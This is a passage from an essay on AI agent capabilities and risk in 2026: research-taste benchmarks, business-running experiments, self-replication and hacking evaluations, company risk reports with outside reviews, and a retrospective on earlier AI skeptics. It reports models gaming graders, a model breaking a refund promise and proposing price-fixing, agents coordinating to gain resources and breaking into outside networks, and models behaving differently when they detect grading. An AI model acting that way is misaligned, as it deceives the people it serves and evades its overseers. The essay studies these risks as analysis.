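Models do very well on work with checkable answers, now including theoretical physics. Researchers wrote 50 unpublished, research-level physics problems with definite answers, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, at an average cost of less than $3 each, according to *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026).

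Agents have not yet shown that they can choose well which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, a study published in August 2026, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked models to pick the better of two research proposals in AI safety. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77% for people. With so few pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points, so even 60% is modest evidence of judgment. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November on newer models, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

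*IdeaTaste* (2026) evaluated models' research proposals without expert ratings. It gave six models the literature of four research fields as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in choosing which papers to cite and 18% in matching ideas. They chose the right topics and methods but seldom the specific approaches that researchers went on to try.

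That comparison underrates a model that has a brilliant idea nobody else had in 2026, because the idea would match nothing. But this probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The TASTE results, which rely on expert judgment instead, also show models doing worse than people.

Newer tests may help close the gap. Two more appeared in October: *rTaste* (2026), on judgment in the early stages of research, and *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts. But any test that a computer can score can also be used as a reward for training, which brings back the problem of agents pursuing the wrong target. A model rewarded for matching next year's papers would learn to predict research fashions, and one rewarded according to another model's ratings would learn to produce whatever that model rates highly.

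*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but often failing to work out what the user wanted. The model also seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which suggests it may have learned to satisfy graders rather than users. This is one experienced user's summary of a mostly negative reception, not a controlled test, but it fits the results of training against imperfect graders.

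The lack of good ways to score judgment limits the danger by making agents worse at plans that depend on it, such as deciding whom to trust or when to abandon an approach that isn't working. But it also adds to the danger by pushing developers toward graders that a capable model can satisfy without doing the work. Models' judgment has not improved steadily, unlike their programming and physics. The November models were stronger than the August ones on most other tests but no better at judging research.

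### Earning money and running unattended

A machine that supported itself would have to earn money, rent or steal computing power, and keep going for months without a person restarting it. Researchers have tested parts of this by giving models a small business to run.

In March 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model could search the web, set prices, order stock and message customers, and people restocked the shop for a fee. The model ran the shop for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and it let staff talk it into discounts even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for about $15, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. In a second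 phase later that year, newer models with better cost-tracking tools largely eliminated unprofitable weeks.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated version in which a model manages a vending machine for several simulated months. In the first tests, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one human who tried it, but every model had some runs that failed. In one, the model treated a routine $2 daily fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in a harder version.

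Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and it proposed fixing prices with competing machines. It appears to have recognized that it was in a simulation, so it might treat real customers better. Still, the bank balance was a crude target, and the more capable model pursued it dishonestly.

By late 2026, a lack of marketable skills was probably no longer the main obstacle. If a model can do a physicist's day of work for under $3, it could cover its running costs by charging a tiny fraction of a physicist's wage. But it would still need customers, a bank and a hosting company, all of which usually want to know whom they are dealing with. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the separate skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. The best models could rent cloud computers and write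 programs that copied themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

The longer even a competent runaway agent operates, the more likely it is to have been discovered. If there is a 1% chance each day that somebody notices an odd bill and closes its account, the agent has about a 16% chance of lasting half a year. But an account lasts 100 days on average at that risk, so if each copy of the agent could fund a new one every 50 days, new copies would appear faster than people shut old ones down.

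The incidents of summer 2026 showed the agents' desire for resources more clearly than their ability to survive on them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a follow-up to the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe successive groups of OpenAI's agents that coordinated to acquire resources and internet access. The three campaign against the technology and call these groups "civilizations", but they also report that the groups kept getting wiped out. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off.

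An agent trying to run independently would also need a copy of its weights, which companies try to keep secret. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so a person could set one up to earn enough to cover its running costs without stealing any weights. The business experiments are too small and too old to show how long such an agent would last in 2026.

### Harm through computers and harm in the physical world

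Several of these gaps nearly disappear when the harm is digital. An agent breaking into a network needs no body. It often finds out immediately whether a login or command worked, which is close to having a program check each step. It can usually retry after a failure, and it may need hours rather than months.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability at the time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the agent has to find its own way into a company network that security experts have reviewed and that contains no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its last attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the July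 attack, failed every time.

Twelve successes in a row don't prove perfect reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. But the change from never succeeding to always succeeding took only one generation of models, much faster than anything in robotics. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public would not get the same help from the models.

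Agents have already affected real companies by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

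AI's limited physical abilities still protect people from machines that would have to build things, repair them or hold territory. They offer less protection from an agent that uses equipment already connected to a network. Tampering with a hospital's scheduling system or a factory's controller can cause physical harm. An agent can also pay people to do physical work, or deceive them into doing it. And armies are connecting AI to weapons. Smith's summary of the AI100 report describes military AI as having gone from speculation to a transformative force in active conflicts.

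An agent does not need to support itself to do this kind of damage, since its developer or user pays for the computer. Whether it can support itself matters more for how long the harm lasts. If people can trace an attack to an account and close that account, they may be able to contain an attack they failed to prevent.

### Low risk because of limited ability

The companies' own safety arguments rely heavily on these gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, points out that the previous report had rated it "very low". Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to do harm unnoticed, and then makes claims about the models'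 inclinations.

In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples kept out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

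The review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it let the unflattering verdict appear and removed nothing.

METR had reasoned similarly before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The review found serious faults in the evidence, including a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because other tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work. By November the margin of safety was smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models had posed a low risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning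 threshold.

The same month, METR (2026) published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

An argument that relies on agents' limited ability stops holding as their ability grows. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably came from AI systems doing part of the research. At the new pace, a gap that would have taken a year to close would take about six months, with a range of four to nine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that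 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

Cotra wrote in September that it was hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. The limits of what agents can do are also becoming harder to find. In June, METR's 38 hardest software tasks were not enough to establish what Mythos 5 could not do, and METR would have needed to build harder ones. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

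## Why the skeptics misjudged it

In 2012 the computer scientist Peter Bentley wished that AI were on track to produce "something as clever as a frog." He was answering questions about AI risk from Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong skeptic who had asked why a clever machine would misread "make people happy". Kruel emailed his questions to researchers and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series to 2011–2013.

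The replies are useful because their writers did not know how things would turn out. They are not a fair sample, though, since many people declined to answer. One explained that he or she was "a roboticist and not a futurist". Kruel also changed the wording between rounds, partly because "human-level" intelligence confused people. Those who gave numbers disagreed widely:

| Researcher | 10% chance of human-level AI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance that badly made AI causes extinction |
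|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 | about 0.1% |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | "unlikely but not inconceivable" |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | gave no number |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 | under 1% |
| Michael Littman | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 | "epsilon" (negligible) |
| Tim Finin | in 20 years | in 100 years | in 200 years | 0.1% |

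Few skeptics shared Brooks's view that dangerous AI was centuries away. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave even odds that machines could do 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance that they would become vastly superhuman within five years of that. Yet he put the risk of extinction this century at one in ten thousand. A mistake about timing can't explain that estimate, so the skeptics' views on speed and on danger need separate explanations.

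### How well anyone could forecast AI

Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, is a reason not to expect much from either side's forecasts. Brooks reported on Robohub that the predictions tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. For example, someone writing in 1960 would predict 1980, and someone writing in 1990 would predict 2010. Forecasts that move with the calendar are little help in judging when AI will arrive.

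Experts could be wrong even about a narrow task in their own specialty. In early 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional Go player, but only with a four-stone head start. Coulom told *Wired* that a program might win without a handicap in about ten years, but that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the following year.

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. By 2022, after six years of progress that included GPT-3, that date had moved only one year earlier, to 2060. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and took place the year after ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

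The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than ChatGPT did. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines that can do every task better than people was 2047, but the 50% date for machines that can fully automate every occupation was 2116. A machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so many respondents evidently had no settled view of the timing.

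The 2016 forecasts for particular tasks are more informative. Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, and a program to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it could write the essay, while robots were still much slower than people at folding laundry. The errors followed a pattern, rather than the random scatter that bad luck would produce, because researchers underestimated progress in language and overestimated progress in physical tasks.

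### Not foreseeing what a machine could learn from text

One would expect that pattern from people who had worked out how hard it is to learn from nothing but had overlooked how much a machine could learn from human writing. William Uther, an AI researcher who knew the theory well, made this mistake explicitly in his reply to Kruel. He wrote that social skills require understanding people. Since nobody had a mathematical model of people to load into a machine, he reasoned, it could learn only by interacting with them, which would take time and willing humans. He considered having it talk to everyone on the planet at once, which he thought would be tricky to organize, but he did not consider having it read what people had already written.

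Paul Cohen, then at the University of Arizona, came closer. He was "quite sure" that a machine that could understand what it read would become vastly more productive than people within days, weeks or months. But he thought that understanding had to come first, and that it was "well beyond our grasp." Language models learned to understand text by training on it, so learning to understand and learning from reading, which Cohen treated as separate steps, turned out to be largely the same process.

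It would be unfair to expect people in 2012 to have foreseen this. The year before, Ilya Sutskever, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network to predict text one character at a time. Given the words "The meaning of life is", the network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". The grammar was impressive, but a reasonable reader would not have concluded that a bigger version could repair an online shop.

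This explanation accounts for more of the error than any other, but it doesn't apply to Go. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and still became superhuman sooner than experts had expected. Many people had also overestimated how hard it is to learn from scratch, at least in a world with fixed rules and a perfect simulator.

### Expecting to join the parts by hand

Brooks had seen no one trying to connect Watson and the Roomba. Littman, who studies reinforcement learning, described human intelligence to Kruel as "layer upon layer of interacting subsystems", most of them hard to get right. He expected the last few to add very little, so the final five years before human-level AI would be "pretty boring".

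People who think this way will tend to multiply small probabilities together. Suppose a dangerous agent needs four parts, and each has a 20% chance of being ready in 15 years. If the parts are independent, the chance of getting all four is

$$0.2^4 = 0.0016$$

or about one in 600. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of some general advance that would raise each part's chance to 70%, while without it each has a chance of about 14.4%. Each part still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of getting all four is now

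$$0.1 \times 0.7^4 + 0.9 \times 0.144^4 \approx 0.024$$

which is 15 times higher. Pretraining was an advance of this kind, because the same model supplied common sense, planning and the ability to use tools. Demski's own estimate in the table has the same structure. He multiplied five conditions, including a machine's having long-term goals and no equally capable rivals, to get 0.00045, and rounded up to allow for other scenarios. He worried that he had found so many factors that lowered the risk because those were the ones he had looked for.

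Some researchers expected the parts to be combined through learning rather than by hand. On the last day of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that within eight years a single system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed". He was right that learning would combine the parts, but his date was a little early. DeepMind's Gato, a network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm, appeared in 2022 and could not hear.

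The skeptics' assumption has also held up better for robots, because engineers still have to work on grip, balance and safety separately.

### Arguing about a machine nobody built

Much of the public debate was about a machine that maximizes a formula written by its programmers. Some LessWrong readers suspected that Kruel's experts were unworried because they did not know about AIXI and similar theories of ideal agents, so Kruel added a question about these theories. Pat Hayes, who had worked on AI for decades, replied that he knew them but did not consider them "directly relevant to actual AI practice". One LessWrong commenter had warned that mentioning AIXI would mark Kruel as an outsider, because even fairly open-minded machine-learning researchers thought it was silly.

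Some of those worried about AI expected the breakthrough to come from theory. Demski told Kruel about a phone call in which Yudkowsky asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic for reasoning if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky decided that working together would be too risky. Yudkowsky also said that with that logic, it might take only a year to build an AI capable of improving itself to superintelligence. The systems that arrived came instead from prediction, enormous amounts of text, and trial and error, and they worked, though imperfectly, without any such logic.

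Practitioners sometimes described future AI better. Pei Wang, who was trying to build a general AI, wrote that experience would shape an AI's behavior as much as its initial design, so people could not make an AI friendly but would "have to educate" it. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's 2012 dialogue with Ben Goertzel, who was also building general AI, one of Goertzel's defenders objected to the idea of a single utility function because Goertzel's system had dozens of reasoning processes, each with its own measure of success. The reply was that the processes together would still amount to a utility function, even if it was not written down anywhere in the machine.

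Both camps therefore spent years on a design that mattered less than they thought. Muehlhauser and Helm had set reinforcement learning aside in a footnote. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Littman had worked on reinforcement learning for most of his career and called it a key technology for human-level AI. He was thinking about roughly the right kind of machine, yet he still considered the danger negligible. Wang was also right that training would matter, but did not foresee that it could teach a model to study its grader.

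### Looking for ill will

Hayes thought the idea of extinction by AI was "ludicrous". He saw no reason for a machine to have emotional attitudes toward people or a desire for power unless someone built them in. He pictured AI as an unworldly scholar who answers people's questions and has no wish to change the world. Uther wrote that researchers were working on "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation".

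These answers treat goals as something like feelings, and LessWrong readers objected that indifference was what worried them. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not need to hate it to break into it.

The confusion continued in public debate. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, quotes Littman's remark that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were "simply not realistic". In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he still thought human-level AI was very far off. Amii's podcast page *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025) quotes him as saying, "Programs are not in charge, they're programs". Programs do lack legal authority and depend on people for funding, but those facts don't help predict what a program will do when given an impossible task.

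However, the private answers were often more careful than the public slogans. Uther and Bentley both thought a machine could do harm without malice. Uther wrote that problems with AI would be less like *Terminator* and more like *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the story behind the enchanted broom that Soares later used as a warning. Bentley thought that if AI ever killed us, it would be by accident, because we had relied on something too stupid.

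Confidence in ordinary engineering reassured the skeptics. Uther thought an off switch was usually a simple solution. Hall recommended standard quality assurance and testing. In the discussion of Hayes's interview, an engineer proposed a street lamp that keeps a corner's brightness within a comfortable band, pays a rising price for the resources it uses, and plans only five years ahead. The engineer wrote that it would be surprising to see such a lamp "plotting to destroy the sun."

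That design would probably be safe if someone could build it as described, but it is hard to penalize the lamp for everything it uses, including other people's computers. The July agents also had a small goal and a short time horizon, but their score did not account for the harm to Hugging Face. Engineers who expected testing to catch such problems underestimated how differently a model might behave once it detected that it was being graded.

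### Outsiders, embarrassment and separate conversations

Every time Littman's group demonstrated a learning robot, someone asked whether it was the first step toward Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Littman compared this to being asked whether he had stopped beating his wife, and said the question ended all useful discussion. Hayes suspected the field of "general AI" existed only because its members were frustrated that most real experts found their "hysterical" predictions implausible.

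Researchers also had reason to distrust big claims. Funding had collapsed after failed promises in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. David Plaisted, a computer scientist, told Kruel he was surprised that people weren't more concerned about AI. He was not worried himself, because the problems seemed so hard and human-level AI always took longer than people expected.

It was not easy for researchers to join the discussion on LessWrong. After reading the comments on their answers, one expert wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another reader complained that commenters were uncharitable to people who almost certainly knew more about machine learning than they did. The interviews also circulated as reassurance about AI's risks. IIIM's *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, from an Icelandic AI institute, introduces two of the interviews by saying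 that, "fortunately", experts believe there are limits to what AI could control.

But the two groups were never as separate as this suggests. Legg ranked AI as the greatest threat to human survival and ran research at a leading laboratory. Nilsson called LessWrong's goals "extremely important!" and worried that only people who already agreed were reading it. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) discusses a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who checked what prominent researchers had said and found less disagreement than the press implied. Alexander joked that believers and skeptics both recommended not panicking and having a few bright people start on the problem.

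Social causes explain well why so few researchers looked closely at the argument (Karnofsky later found that many had not), but they explain much less about the mistakes of those who did. Uther, for example, explained his reasoning in full, and his mistake about learning from people was technical.

### Brooks marks his own work

Brooks has publicly graded his predictions with specific dates every January since 2018, and he has promised to continue until 2050. Hardly anyone on either side has done as much. In January 2026, he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well and that, if anything, he had been "a little too optimistic".

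Brooks answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published the key idea. Google researchers had described the transformer, the network design behind language models, six months earlier. Brooks admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and that he was lucky with the date. At one point he thought it might be a mixture of neural networks and symbolic logic.

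Brooks's robotics forecasts have done best. He had said that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would not appear even as a laboratory demonstration before 2026. By January he had seen none. That summer, he graded two of his 2028 predictions early, that there would be no robot that could help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and none that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he has good grounds for saying that homes are hard for robots.

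The format of Brooks's predictions favors him, though. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so he is wrong only if it happens sooner. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a nearly perfect record so far. Brooks does take some risk in the other direction. He predicted that a major city would reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, and he now says that prediction is in grave danger.

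The list also leaves out what changed most. None of its AI and robotics items is about when a program could do a programmer's work for a day or a week without help, so Brooks could grade his predictions honestly and still miss this development. In January 2026 he described coding assistants as real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field." By November, the longest time horizon was about a work week.

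Brooks's newer forecast applies well to agents, and few people in AI safety would dispute it after the summer of 2026. He expects developers to surround language models with mechanisms that constrain them, and thinks the main competition will be over those mechanisms.

### What was reasonable in 2014

The skeptics look more foolish in hindsight than they were. Even on LessWrong, Brooks's essay got a fairly friendly reception. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI [LINK]*, one reader agreed with most of it and thought that safety research was probably mostly premature. Another agreed that human-level AI was unlikely within a few decades, but noted that Brooks had not addressed machines that are merely indifferent to people. A third also thought human-level AI was most likely far off, but did not endorse the advice to relax, because starting early improved the chances of engineering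 safety in time.

Given the evidence in 2014, it was reasonable to think that robots would learn slowly, that no existing program understood language, and that the systems of the day were harmless. It was much less reasonable to infer a wait of "centuries" or a probability of zero. Even good evidence can hardly change such extreme estimates. Suppose someone in 2014 gave a 5% chance that within 15 years, agents would pursue scores against their users' wishes on real computer networks. Evidence 20 times as likely if that were true as if it were false would raise the estimate to about 51%. The same evidence would raise an estimate of 0.01% to only 0.2%, and it would leave an estimate of zero unchanged.

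The worried side also missed the role of text. In the discussion of Littman's interview, one commenter argued that a dangerous machine wouldn't need to talk, only to be good at physics and engineering, which seemed easier to formalize than other human skills. Machines instead learned to talk first, which let developers state goals in words, something MIRI had not planned for. The person who replied to Brooks did a little better, expecting approximations of ideal reasoning to become practical with more computing power. A network that predicts text well also compresses it, and AIXI likewise favors short descriptions of the data.

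Many on that side also pictured one machine outwitting everybody. Hall, whom Kruel's readers counted among the unworried, told Kruel that someone with a human-level AI could make 20,000 copies and organize them like Google, and that the only difficulty would be expense. Demski expected different versions, with different jobs and experiences, to cooperate with people more than with one another. The July attack was closer to Hall's picture, since copies of one model cooperated with one another against the wishes of the people who ran them.

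Some people who remained worried had already given up part of the original case before language models became famous. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, explains that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, although he still considered AI safety a high priority. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who disagreed with the field's standard views more than the interviewer had expected. Many now thought that the first human-level AI would be a larger language model with some new tweaks and a scaffold around it, which is very different from the hand-written paperclip counter that Dmytry had set out to refute.
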